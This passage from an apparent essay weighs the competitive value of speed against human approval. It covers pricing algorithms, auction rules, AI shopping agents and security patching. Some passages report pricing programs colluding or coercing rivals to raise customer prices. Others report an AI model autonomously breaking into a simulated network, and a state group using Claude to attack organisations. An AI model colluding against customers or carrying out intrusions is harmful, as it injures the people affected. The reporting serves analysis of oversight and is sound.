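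*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) compared daily prices before and after the change. The retailer that left began to change its prices less often than its rivals and raised its margin by 5.9 cents a litre, while the others raised theirs by 3.4 cents. These were increases of around 50 per cent. The regulator had hoped for more competition, but prices rose and stayed high for years.

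| | Retailer that lost the data | The other four |
|---|---|---|
| Change in margin, cents per litre | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Change in market share | −33% | +45% on average |
| Change in daily profit | +4% | +38% to +77% |

The changes all go in the direction that the price game predicts. The slower firm raises its price most, loses customers and still makes slightly more money. The delay here was an information lag, whereas the weekly retailers had a decision lag, but rivals care only that the firm cannot respond soon. Byrne and colleagues had detailed prices but had to estimate profits with a model of where drivers buy petrol, so the 4 per cent is less certain than the rise in margins. This was also a single case, and the retailer gave up its data to settle a lawsuit, so the case does not show that firms choose to be slow to raise profits.

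The retailer's 4 per cent gain came with the loss of a third of its market share. A board that judged its managers by market share would call this a disaster and demand the data back. The board might be right if the rivals used their much larger gains to open new stations and take over the market. Premise 3, that rivals will exploit whoever keeps the delay, fails here if exploiting means reducing the slower firm's profit, but not if it means pulling ahead of that firm. Both sides cannot gain in a contest where one can gain only what the other loses, such as a race to trade at an outdated price.

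### Two rules at once

If both shops are fast, prices fall back to the competitive level only when each shop picks its best price at every moment. Prices can stay high if both shops commit to rules. In Brown and MacKay's example, a shop that charges p while its rival charges r sells 1 − p + r. Suppose each shop's program always charges 1 + r/3. The two programs settle at a price of 1.5, which is also the price the shops would choose as a cartel. Neither shop can do better by changing its program, because the other program would respond to any price cut by cutting its own price by a third as much. The rule contains no threat and no agreement, and an outsider who did not know the demand could easily mistake it for ordinary competition.

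This may be closer to what happens at German petrol stations. Brown and MacKay report a study by Assad and colleagues in which, in places with just two stations, prices rose only after both had adopted pricing software. The price game with one fast and one slow shop predicts an increase as soon as the first adopts it. The German result suggests that the two programs had either learned to collude or committed their owners to rules like the one above.

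### Speed as a threat

In the price game so far, the fast shop only charges the best price for the moment. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, ask what happens if it also commits to a rule for many weeks ahead. In their main example, a shop that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 1 − 3p/4 + r/2. The slow shop knows the fast shop's rule. The fast shop's program charges 1.93 as long as the slow shop charges 2.15. If the slow shop charges anything else, the program immediately switches to the fast shop's best price against that price.

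| | Price: fast firm | Price: slow firm | Profit: fast firm | Profit: slow firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed, no commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One firm faster, no commitment | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| One firm faster and committed to a rule | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Cartel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The slow firm earns 0.76 if it obeys and at most 0.76 if it disobeys, by charging 1.14 and accepting the fast firm's reply of 1.05. The fast firm sets its target prices to give the slow firm just enough reason to comply, and keeps nearly all the extra profit. Its profit is 61 per cent higher than when the two firms are equally fast.

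The plan needs speed because otherwise the slow firm could undercut the fast one and make most of its sales before it was punished. It also needs commitment because the fast firm would otherwise break the plan. Once its rival charges 2.15, the fast firm could cut its own price to 1.38 and earn about 1.43 for a while, and a rival who expected this would never charge 2.15. A program that the firm seldom changes removes the temptation. Like the agent of the absent house buyer, it is useful because it won't do what its principal would be tempted to do. Automatic retaliation in war relies on the same logic.

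The slow firm is still no worse off than it would be at equal speed, so it gains nothing by catching up. If its disadvantage is small, it can even earn more than the fast firm. Customers do worse than under a cartel, because the slow firm charges more than the cartel price and the fast firm charges only slightly less. The firms' combined profit is also slightly lower than a cartel's, but the fast firm accepts this because the slow firm's excessive price brings it more customers.

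A slow firm may not know its rival's rule, so Brown and MacKay also studied one that only experiments with its own price and moves it in whichever direction raises profit. The fast firm can still steer it by keeping its own price in proportion to the slow firm's. Each price cut by the slow firm then brings in fewer customers than it otherwise would, and the slow firm concludes that its customers do not care much about price. Its price settles at 1.73 if the fast firm reacts instantly and at 1.33 if the reaction takes half the time between the slow firm's price changes. Under this simpler rule, prices do not exceed the cartel level. Coercion is also weaker when there are more firms, although with ten slow rivals prices are still 18 per cent above the competitive level.

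All of this is theory, and it depends on only one firm having such a program. Fast, automated pricing does exist. Brown and MacKay quote the United States Federal Trade Commission, which says that Amazon estimated it could detect price changes for thousands of popular products almost anywhere on the internet within hours, and that Amazon responds automatically. They also quote sellers of pricing software who promise to react to competitors within 90 seconds. Neither example shows that any firm has pushed a rival's price up in this way.

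Competition law mostly deals with agreements between firms, and these firms have made none. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that antitrust law therefore cannot solve the problem, and that governments should regulate when and how firms set prices.

### When people delegate to AI

Experiments suggest that people can also use an artificial delegate to bind themselves. Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a game in which group members repeatedly decide how much to pay into a common fund. If the fund misses its target, everyone risks losing the money they kept. Some participants had to let an artificial agent play the whole game for them. Groups that delegated contributed more and reached the target more often, although participants expected artificial agents to contribute less than people. The researchers suggested that the agents worked as commitment devices, because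 their owners could no longer yield to the temptation to hold back or stop paying when others seemed stingy. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents.

In 2019 Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found something similar with simulated self-driving cars. People who programmed a car in advance chose more cooperative behaviour than people who made each decision as it came up. The researchers' explanation was that programming made the immediate selfish reward less prominent. If that is right, the benefit comes from deciding beforehand, and a person who wrote down a plan and stuck to it might cooperate just as much.

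The artificial agents in these experiments mainly changed what their own principals did, whereas the house buyer's agent in Schelling's case works by changing what the owner does. Neither experiment depended on speed, and they cover a narrow range of games. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

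Even a perfectly obedient delegate may leave its principal badly off. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) describes two self-driving cars that can each take the motorway or the coast road. A car's journey is worth 6 on the motorway and 2 on the coast. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers the value by 3 for each car on the motorway or by 2 for each on the coast. Suppose the passengers value the journeys exactly as the cars do. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had cooperated and one had taken the coast, the passengers' total would have been 8 instead of 6.

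Sourbut and colleagues prove that this loss can be almost as large as the whole difference between the best and worst possible results, even if every agent shares its principal's aims and pursues them perfectly. Similarly, in the output game, each manager does exactly what the owner intended, yet both owners end up poorer. Good results for the principals therefore require agents that both do what their principals want and can work together. But cooperation between agents is good only for the people they represent. If two shops' pricing programs learn to cooperate, the shops benefit by charging their customers more.

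Sourbut and colleagues take each principal's agent as given. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of agent as a game, as Vickers did with managers. In their example, two parties use AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each chooses an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. Both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a platform could ban the tool, which would raise the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. But the second party would get only 3.85, so it would have a reason to oppose the ban. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that cost and bargaining power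 can lead firms to choose delegates badly even when speed is not a factor.

### Handing over the whole strategy

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* argues that delegation could result in much calmer competition. People who expect delegation to spread often expect fiercer competition, as fast programs find every profitable opening. The paper's mathematical model describes a market where every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model, meaning what the firm does and the resources it uses to do it. Each agent predicts how a huge catalogue of options would perform, picks one and learns from the result, but never finds out what the other options would have earned.

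In time, every agent predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and has no reason to try anything else. Its predictions about untried options may still be wrong. A shop's program might wrongly predict that free delivery loses money, so it never offers it and never collects the evidence that would correct the error. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Profits can stay high because each firm may have settled into a position that no other firm wants to copy.

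People can break the deadlock by adding a new business model to the catalogue, which makes the agent start exploring again. This takes only one decision every few years, so it doesn't matter that humans decide slowly. But the more profitable the agents have made the firm, the less willing managers may be to do this, because a new round of experiments puts those earnings at risk.

The model has no data behind it, and its most important assumption is that people can notice when something is missing from the catalogue but the agents cannot. An AI system that could search for ideas outside its catalogue would not get stuck in the same way, and nothing in the model rules out building one. The model's argument against fiercer competition is more robust, because it depends only on firms having different positions worth keeping. It does not apply where all the firms want the same prize, as in the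 races to trade at outdated share prices, because they have no such positions to settle into.

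## Market rules that reward speed or cancel it

On most stock exchanges, the first order to reach a quote takes it, so traders pay heavily for a lead of a few millionths of a second. Other rules make such a lead worthless. Whether Premise 3 holds, that rivals will exploit whoever keeps the delay, can therefore depend on the market's rules, even with the same traders and technology.

### The last seconds of an online auction

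Around 2000, eBay and Amazon both ran online auctions under nearly the same rules. A bidder entered a maximum, and the site's software raised the bid just enough to stay ahead of everyone else, up to that maximum. The winner paid slightly more than the second-highest maximum. The maximum was a policy set in advance, so speed should not have mattered. A bidder who knew what an item was worth could enter that figure days early and do nothing more.

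eBay closed each auction at a fixed time, while Amazon automatically extended an auction until ten minutes had passed without a new bid.

Suppose Ann would pay up to $100 for a vase and Ben would pay up to $110. Ben has entered a maximum bid of $50 and plans to raise it if someone outbids him. If Ann enters $100 well before the auction closes, Ben responds and wins the vase for about $101. If she enters $100 five seconds before eBay closes the auction, Ben has no time to respond, and she wins it for about $51. On Amazon, her late bid would give Ben another ten minutes to respond, so she would gain nothing by waiting.

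In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002), Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels compared 480 auctions on eBay and Amazon. On eBay, the last bid came in the final five minutes in 40 per cent of auctions for computers and 59 per cent of those for antiques. On Amazon, the figure was about 3 per cent for both. Experienced bidders tended to bid later than beginners on eBay but not on Amazon, which suggests that they had learned whether bidding late helped under each site's rules. Late bidding was probably more common for antiques because other people can infer from an expert's early bid that an item is worth having.

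Some eBay bidders waited at their computers with a clock, and others paid services such as eSnipe to bid for them. The closing rule thus created demand for fast delegates, although the software needed no judgement. Ben could also have protected himself without speed by entering $110 at the start. Ann's late bid would then have failed, and Ben would have paid about $101.

The comparison between the sites has a weakness, because eBay had many more bidders and different goods for sale. Dan Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth removed these differences in a laboratory test, *An Experimental Analysis of Ending Rules in Internet Auctions* (2005). Pairs of participants bid for an imaginary item that was worth a different random amount, between $6 and $10, to each of them. The winner received the item's value to them minus the price. Each participant took part in 18 auctions under one of three sets of rules.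 One set copied Amazon's extension and two copied eBay's fixed close. Last-moment bids always arrived in one eBay version and had an 80 per cent chance of arriving in the other, since real late bids sometimes fail.

As participants gained practice, they bid late more often under eBay's rule and less often under Amazon's. The ending rule was therefore enough to produce the difference seen on the real sites. Sellers also received higher prices under Amazon's rule. Yet Amazon later gave up its auctions while eBay's continued, so a rule that cancels speed does not guarantee a marketplace's success. Buyers go where the sellers are, and most sellers were on eBay.

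### Trading in batches

An exchange can cancel a small speed advantage in a different way. Suppose a dealer offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.00, and public news then raises their value to $10.05. Five fast traders try to buy at the old price while the dealer tries to cancel the offer. If the exchange handles messages one at a time and all six are equally fast, the dealer cancels in time only one time in six. Otherwise, one of the five traders gains $50 at the dealer's expense.

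Budish, Cramton and Shim, whose work on the gaps between Chicago and New York prices came up earlier, proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. With an interval of a tenth of a second, one would work like this:

1. The exchange collects orders and cancellations for a tenth of a second without acting on any of them.
2. It then adds up how many shares people want to buy and sell at each price.
3. It finds the price at which the two amounts match, and carries out all the trades at that single price.
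4. Unfilled orders wait for the next batch unless their owners cancel them.

The dealer's cancellation now counts if it arrives any time in the same tenth of a second. If the dealer misses the news altogether, the five traders have to bid against each other, because they want 5,000 shares between them and only 1,000 are for sale. Any trader who offers less than $10.05 can expect a rival to offer more, so the price rises to about $10.05 and the dealer loses almost nothing. The traders now compete on price instead of speed, which helps the person they are trading with.

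A lead also matters much less often in a batch auction. The median winning margin in the London races was 46 millionths of a second, and a lead that small helps only if the news comes so late in the interval that the faster message gets in and the slower one misses it. If news is equally likely to come at any moment, this happens about once in 2,200 times. In the earlier race for a prize of 10, a firm paid 3 for speed because speed was worth 5 to it. If speed decided only one race in 2,200, it would be worth about 0.002, and neither firm would buy it.

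The interval between auctions has to be longer than the lead it is meant to cancel. An interval of a tenth of a second puts the fastest computers on equal terms with slightly slower ones but doesn't help a person who needs two minutes to read the news. Many exchanges already hold longer auctions at the start and end of each trading day, and a fund manager can take part in those without fast equipment. Protecting a two-hour human approval step would require an interval of more than two hours, which may be acceptable to a pension fund but not to a bank that has to cover a risk immediately.

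### Rain on the microwave links

Bad weather offers a test of what happens when fast traders lose their speed advantage. Heavy rain or snow disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York, and the few firms that use them must then use slower cables. A storm over Ohio has little to do with the value of American shares, so any change in trading during the storm probably comes from the lost speed advantage.

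In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020), the rain study mentioned earlier, Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found that adverse selection and the cost of trading both fell when rain slowed the fastest traders. They found similar effects when other traders gained access to equally fast information, which removed the microwave advantage for a longer period. The harm therefore seems to come more from the gap in speed between traders than from speed itself. A rule that closes the gap could help even if computers still make every decision.

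### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds on purpose. The best-known one is at IEX, an American exchange that sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. When the price of a share rises elsewhere, a fast trader may send IEX an order to buy at the old price. While the order is in the coil, IEX's computer receives the new price and adjusts certain orders that customers have tied to the market price, so the old price is no longer available when the trader's order arrives.

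The delay protects the dealer only because of the adjustment. If an exchange delayed every message by the same amount, the dealer's cancellation and the fast trader's order would still arrive in the same sequence. In a laboratory market described in *Do Speed Bumps Curb Low-Latency Investment?* (2021), Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican found that an equal delay for everyone left spending on speed unchanged. A delay only for those who take other people's quotes reduced it, but only by about 20 per cent.

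Results from real exchanges have been mixed. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha added a delay of one to three milliseconds to orders that trade against posted quotes, but let dealers post and cancel large enough quotes without delay. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), by Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf, concluded that this helped dealers on Alpha and made trading more expensive elsewhere. When a large investor split an order among several exchanges, a dealer could see the first parts trade elsewhere and withdraw a quote on Alpha before the last part got through the delay. A Bank of Canada paper, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), found no effect on trading costs across the whole market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate, but neither study found the general fall in costs that supporters of such delays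 hope for.

In 2017, the exchange NYSE American introduced a delay like IEX's, then dropped it about two years later. When IEX extended its protection to publicly displayed quotes, the trading firm Citadel Securities sued to block the change and lost in 2022.

These disappointments are evidence against particular designs. The Canadian delay gave dealers a new lead over investors rather than cancelling leads. These results also show how hard it is for one exchange to change the rules when the same shares trade on a dozen others.

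### Why an exchange may prefer the race

Eric Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim explain in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2019) why an exchange might not adopt batch auctions, even if they make trading cheaper and so should attract customers. American shares trade on many exchanges, and brokers can easily send an order to whichever has the best price, so no exchange can charge much for a trade. But each exchange controls access to its own computers, so it can charge for faster data and for space next to its machines, and traders in a race have to buy both.

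The first exchange to hold batch auctions would probably win business. Its rivals would then copy it, and afterwards none of them could charge much for speed. Existing exchanges therefore do better if no exchange adopts batch auctions. A new exchange has no income from speed to lose, but it might not recover its costs before the others copied it. The paper suggests that a regulator could get batch auctions started by helping the first exchange to adopt them, for instance by temporarily protecting it from imitation.

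Taiwan's stock exchange moved in the opposite direction in March 2020, when it switched from matching orders in batches every few seconds to continuous trading.

### AI buyers that take the first offer

Software that shops for people could create a new race for speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents buy meals or building work from other AI agents that represent restaurants and contractors. A buying agent searches for sellers, exchanges messages with them, receives formal proposals with items and prices, and pays for one. The buying agents mostly accepted the first proposal they received, although no market rule required it.

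First proposals won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the trade. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement gives these rates:

| Buyer's model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

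Bansal and colleagues describe this first-proposal bias as a 10 to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. All the rates in the table are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only 15 purchases. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 14 to 1 depends on a single purchase from the third seller, and one more would halve it. When GPT-4.1 bought from contractors, the ratio was only 4.5 to 1.

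If real shopping agents behaved like this, premise 3 would be true in trades where speed has never mattered. Suppose a restaurant owner checks each offer before sending it and quotes $10 after two minutes. A competitor's software has already quoted $14 after two seconds and made the sale. The owner would have to stop checking offers to sell anything, even though the customer would happily have waited two minutes to save $4.

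### Whether the buyer lost anything

The experiment supports this story only if the later proposals were sometimes better. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses in a companion test of whether buyers prefer sellers at the top of a list, but they do not say whether the businesses were also identical in the test of proposal order. If they were, the buyer saved time by taking the first proposal and gave up no quality. If the proposals did differ, the paper does not report how much better the rejected ones were. In either case, the phrase "speed over quality" overstates the result.

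How much a buyer loses by taking the first offer depends on how much offers vary. If three sellers' prices are spread at random between $10 and $14, the first offer to arrive averages $12 and the lowest of the three averages $11. A buyer who always takes the first offer pays $1 more than necessary on average, a quarter of the range. If all three sellers charge $12, the buyer gains nothing by waiting.

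In the same marketplace, buyers did worse when a search returned 100 sellers instead of three. Their total gain fell by about 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that haste contributed, since a buyer who contacts more unsuitable sellers is more likely to receive a poor offer early. But long conversations also confuse language models, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

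When given a short list of the three best matches, buyers running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They beat a buyer who picks at random among all the sellers that meet the customer's requirements, which a buyer who blindly took the first offer would not usually do. One possible explanation is that these agents compared sellers in their messages and asked only the preferred one for a formal proposal, so the first proposal came from a seller they had already chosen on merit.

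### Offers side by side

Nobody seems to have repeated the arrival-order test on models from late 2026, or to have made the buyers in that marketplace wait for several proposals. Studies in which agents see all offers at once give some idea of what waiting would do.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 models to choose between hotels and showed each pair in both orders. Five small or older models chose the first hotel listed between 88 and 100 per cent of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed a test of whether they responded to anything besides order, although some still leaned towards one position. Most of these 23 could choose a cheaper or better hotel even when it was listed second.

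A strong preference for the first option can also be worth very little money. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications. The models chose the first product nearly every time. The researchers then raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. This took an increase of at most 3.2 per cent for the models that paid close attention to price, 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini and more than 80 per cent for two models that largely ignored price. So if the proposals in Microsoft's test were identical, a small discount might have been enough to overcome a preference that produced a choice rate near 100 per cent.

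These results suggest that waiting would remove most of the reward for speed when the buyer is a capable model, but they don't show that such a model will wait. Patience seems to vary between models. In the simulated trading of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), large GPT agents mostly held out until buyers' and sellers' prices had almost met, while large Gemini agents accepted a gap of about 50 cents.

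Patience can also come from training. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an AI seller facing three buyers whose opening bids, all between $9.00 and $10.50, gave almost no indication of who would pay most. An untrained agent immediately concentrated on the buyer who had bid $10.50. A trained agent first quoted the full list price of $34.99 to all three, and a buyer that had opened at $10.45 raised its bid to $18.00.

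### Making an agent keep looking

The best evidence on a newer model concerns a different kind of haste, stopping a search too early. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) sent shopping agents into imitation online stores where exactly one product was best for the customer. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a high level of reasoning, had to search 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. It bought the best product in 90 per cent of runs when the store treated all products alike, but in none of 50 runs when the store promoted some products and buried others. In each of those 50 runs, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable.

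This experiment tests listing order under heavy manipulation by the store, so it does not measure a bias towards sellers who reply quickly. But it shows a 2026 model choosing an early, acceptable option when it would have gained by continuing. Newer models resist manipulation better in smaller stores. With about 70 products and low reasoning, GPT-5 never found the best product under the same manipulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol found it 52 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent with high reasoning.

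Telling an agent to be careful has less effect than changing the steps it follows. In the large store, instructions to search widely and check before buying raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from zero to 13 per cent. Li and colleagues then had the agent write down the customer's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool to check that its search was complete before it paid. The success rate rose to 80 per cent with both changes and 67 per cent with the checking tool alone. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that telling agents to ignore a product's position on the page did not significantly reduce the effect of position.

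In the smaller store, the extra steps made shopping take about 2.6 times as long. This delay hardly matters to someone buying a laptop, but someone trying to buy the last seat at a concert could lose it.

A buyer's system can also enforce the wait. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) proposes a design for a platform that has accepted a customer's order and must find a supplier before a delivery deadline. The platform contacts all its chosen sellers before any of them has given a final answer, negotiates with them in parallel during a single period, and commits to at most one deal. Having more sellers to ask lets it rely less on raising its price to secure the goods. This resembles a batch auction with one buyer. The design is not a test of whether a language model would otherwise take the first offer, but a model using such a system cannot do so until the period ends.

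The details of the waiting period matter, as they did on eBay. If sellers can see one another's offers and the period ends at a fixed moment, the last to reply can undercut the rest by a cent, which gives faster sellers an advantage again. Keeping offers secret until the end avoids this. Sellers must also keep their offers open while the buyer waits. A restaurant can easily hold a price for ten minutes, but a currency dealer would charge for the risk that the market moves.

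### Who can change the rule

The advantage of speed is easiest to cancel when a buyer has something that sellers want. Governments commonly invite sealed bids for a contract and open them together after a deadline, so a bid submitted a week early has no advantage over one submitted an hour before the close. House sellers sometimes set a date for final offers for the same reason. Anyone who uses a shopping agent could give it a similar rule without asking a platform or a regulator, provided the goods are unlikely to sell out before the deadline.

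The owner of a marketplace can set a rule for everyone who trades there. Amazon did so with its auctions, and a platform for AI agents could hold all proposals for a minute and deliver them together. It might not choose to, because a platform that charged sellers for faster connections would have the same reason as a stock exchange to keep the race going. A regulator can bind competing platforms at once, so none has to go first, but its authority ends at the border and trading may move elsewhere.

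A slow firm can sometimes make slowness less of a disadvantage on its own, as Ben could have done by entering his full maximum early. The headphone shop that waits for its manager could promise to refund the difference to anyone who finds a lower price within two weeks. Customers who trust the promise can buy during the two hours before the manager approves a cut. The promise won't help on a comparison site that ranks shops only by listed price, unless the site changes its ranking rule.

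Some contests have no authority that can set rules the way an exchange does. A criminal who finds a flaw in a company's software can exploit it immediately, and no one can make two armies wait until both have had time to think. In these contests, speed is an advantage even without rules that reward it, and it remains one until the rivals agree to limit it or the slower side makes itself harder to hurt. An agreement needs some way to detect cheating, because each side gains by secretly staying fast while the other slows down. Proposals to pace AI development face the same problem.

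## How much of the delay comes from human approval

A company can't stop criminals from trying to exploit a flaw in its software, but it can try to fix the flaw faster. People who argue for delegation usually assume that human approval causes the delay. If approval takes only a small part of the total time, removing it gains little.

### Approval as a share of the work

Gwern's argument against human overseers rested on Amdahl's law, under which removing a step that takes a share *h* of a work cycle makes the cycle 1/(1 − *h*) times as fast. By the same law, removing overseers saves little time when approval is a small share of the cycle. Suppose a software team needs 100 hours to write, test and install a change, including 5 spent waiting for a manager's approval. Then *h* is 5 per cent, and the team would be about 5 per cent faster without the approval step, a lead that few rivals could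 do much with.

Now suppose better software makes everything else 20 times as fast. The other 95 hours shrink to 4.75, so the whole cycle takes 9.75 hours. Approval now accounts for about 51 per cent of it, and dropping it would double the team's speed. In general, when everything else becomes *m* times faster, approval's share rises from *h* to

h / (h + (1 − h)/m)

The objection that human approval is only a small part of the delay is strong when the rest of the work is slow, but it weakens as machines speed up that work, because approval then makes up a larger share of the delay.

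The manager takes five hours to approve a change in both cases, so dropping the approval saves the same five hours for a customer waiting for a single change. But a team that wants to make as many improvements as possible loses far more than before, because it could now finish another whole change in that time.

Faster software does not speed up every kind of work, so it is a strong assumption that "everything else" gets faster. The second row of the table shows a case in which 45 of the 95 hours are spent on something software cannot speed up, such as waiting until a factory's machines are idle.

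| What changes | Length of cycle | Approval's share | Gain in speed from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 hours | 5% | 5% |
| 50 of the other 95 hours become 20 times faster | 52.5 hours | 10% | 11% |
| All 95 hours become 20 times faster | 9.75 hours | 51% | 105% |
| All 95 hours become 20 times faster, and the manager approves changes in batches of 20 | 5 hours on average | 5% | 5% |

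In the last row, the manager accounts for five hours in every hundred, as at the start. But each approval now covers 20 times as much work, so the manager either examines each change much less closely or judges the batch by a summary. A firm under pressure can in this way keep its approval step but lose most of the control it once provided.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps happen one after another. A team with several projects can work on one while the manager considers another, so approval delays each project without reducing the team's total output. This works until requests arrive faster than the manager can review them. If the manager can review ten changes a day and the software produces thirty, the backlog grows by twenty a day.

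### How quickly attackers move

Some of the best measurements of these delays come from software security. Once a company or researcher discloses a flaw, attackers can use it against anyone who has not yet installed the patch that corrects it. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, VulnCheck, a firm that tracks attacks, identified 884 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in 2025, and reported that about 29 per cent of them were attacked on or before the day they were published. Even a company that installed every patch on the day of publication might have been too late for those flaws.

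Attackers can also act quickly once a flaw becomes public. On 3 December 2025 the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a serious flaw and released a patch. Within hours, Amazon's security staff saw groups linked to China trying to exploit the flaw.

Once inside a network, intruders usually try to move from the first machine to others. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time this takes the breakout time. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before, and a fastest time of 27 seconds. These figures cover only intrusions that CrowdStrike detected, so they may not be typical of all attacks.

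AI could shorten both times. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had passed a security review. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

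The institute, a British government body, had switched off the model's safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Nobody was defending the network, so the test cannot show whether an alert security team would have stopped the attack. Five hours is long enough for a person to step in if they know something is wrong. A model that finds its own way into a network may also use flaws that nobody has disclosed, and faster patching would not help then because there would be no patch to install.

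The attackers in one campaign also kept a human approval step. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. The operators would have had a good reason to drop those human decisions if the delay had been making them lose a race. But they chose their own targets and timing, so they were under less pressure than the defenders.

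### Why patches take weeks

Defenders are much slower than the fastest attackers. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls. Organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of these flaws over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

Approval may account for very little of that time. Before a patch protects anything, someone has to notice it, find the affected machines, test it with the organisation's other software, schedule an interruption and install it. A hospital cannot restart a computer while a surgeon is using it, even if managers have already approved the restart. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Nesara Dissanayake and colleagues, 2022) examined 132 delayed patching tasks over four years in healthcare. Most of the delays occurred while staff were deploying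 patches, and the most prominent cause was difficulty coordinating the people involved.

If a committee meets once a week to approve changes, a patch waits an average of 3.5 days for approval, or 11 per cent of a 32-day process. Abolishing the committee would cut the total to 28.5 days, which would make little difference against an attacker who needs hours. But if automation cut all the other work to one day, waiting for the committee would take up 78 per cent of the remaining 4.5 days.

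Some of the work is already becoming that fast. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, programs searched software for flaws that the organisers had planted and wrote patches for 43 of them, taking about 45 minutes per task. Patches still have to be installed on the machines that need them, and the hospitals lost most of their time at that step.

Some approval steps also seem to achieve very little. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), which draws on surveys of software teams, found that teams needing approval from an outside manager or committee released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from faults, yet their changes failed just as often as other teams'. This does not prove that the approvals were useless, because the results rely on teams' own reports and organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up committees. But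 teams whose members checked one another's work did well, which suggests that a reviewer's understanding of the change matters more than seniority.

Approval is a far larger share of the delay once an intruder is inside the network. Suppose a security program needs one minute to detect an infected laptop and one minute to cut it off from the network, but must wait 20 minutes in between for an analyst to agree. The wait accounts for 91 per cent of the 22 minutes, and removing it would make the response 11 times as fast. A 22-minute response is barely quick enough to stop an intruder who spreads in 29 minutes, and it would be too slow if the analyst took an hour to reply, as may happen at three in the morning.

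Disconnecting a laptop is easy to reverse, so a company can authorise it beforehand and let the analyst reconnect the laptop if the alarm was false. The same company may sensibly require approval before the program shuts down the company's payment system.

### The CrowdStrike update

Testing and gradual release also take time, and a firm that is proud of its speed may cut them along with approval. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, a small file specifying what suspicious behaviour its Falcon security program should look for. The update made the program check a 21st item in a list of only 20, which crashed the whole computer.

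CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many could not restart normally, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

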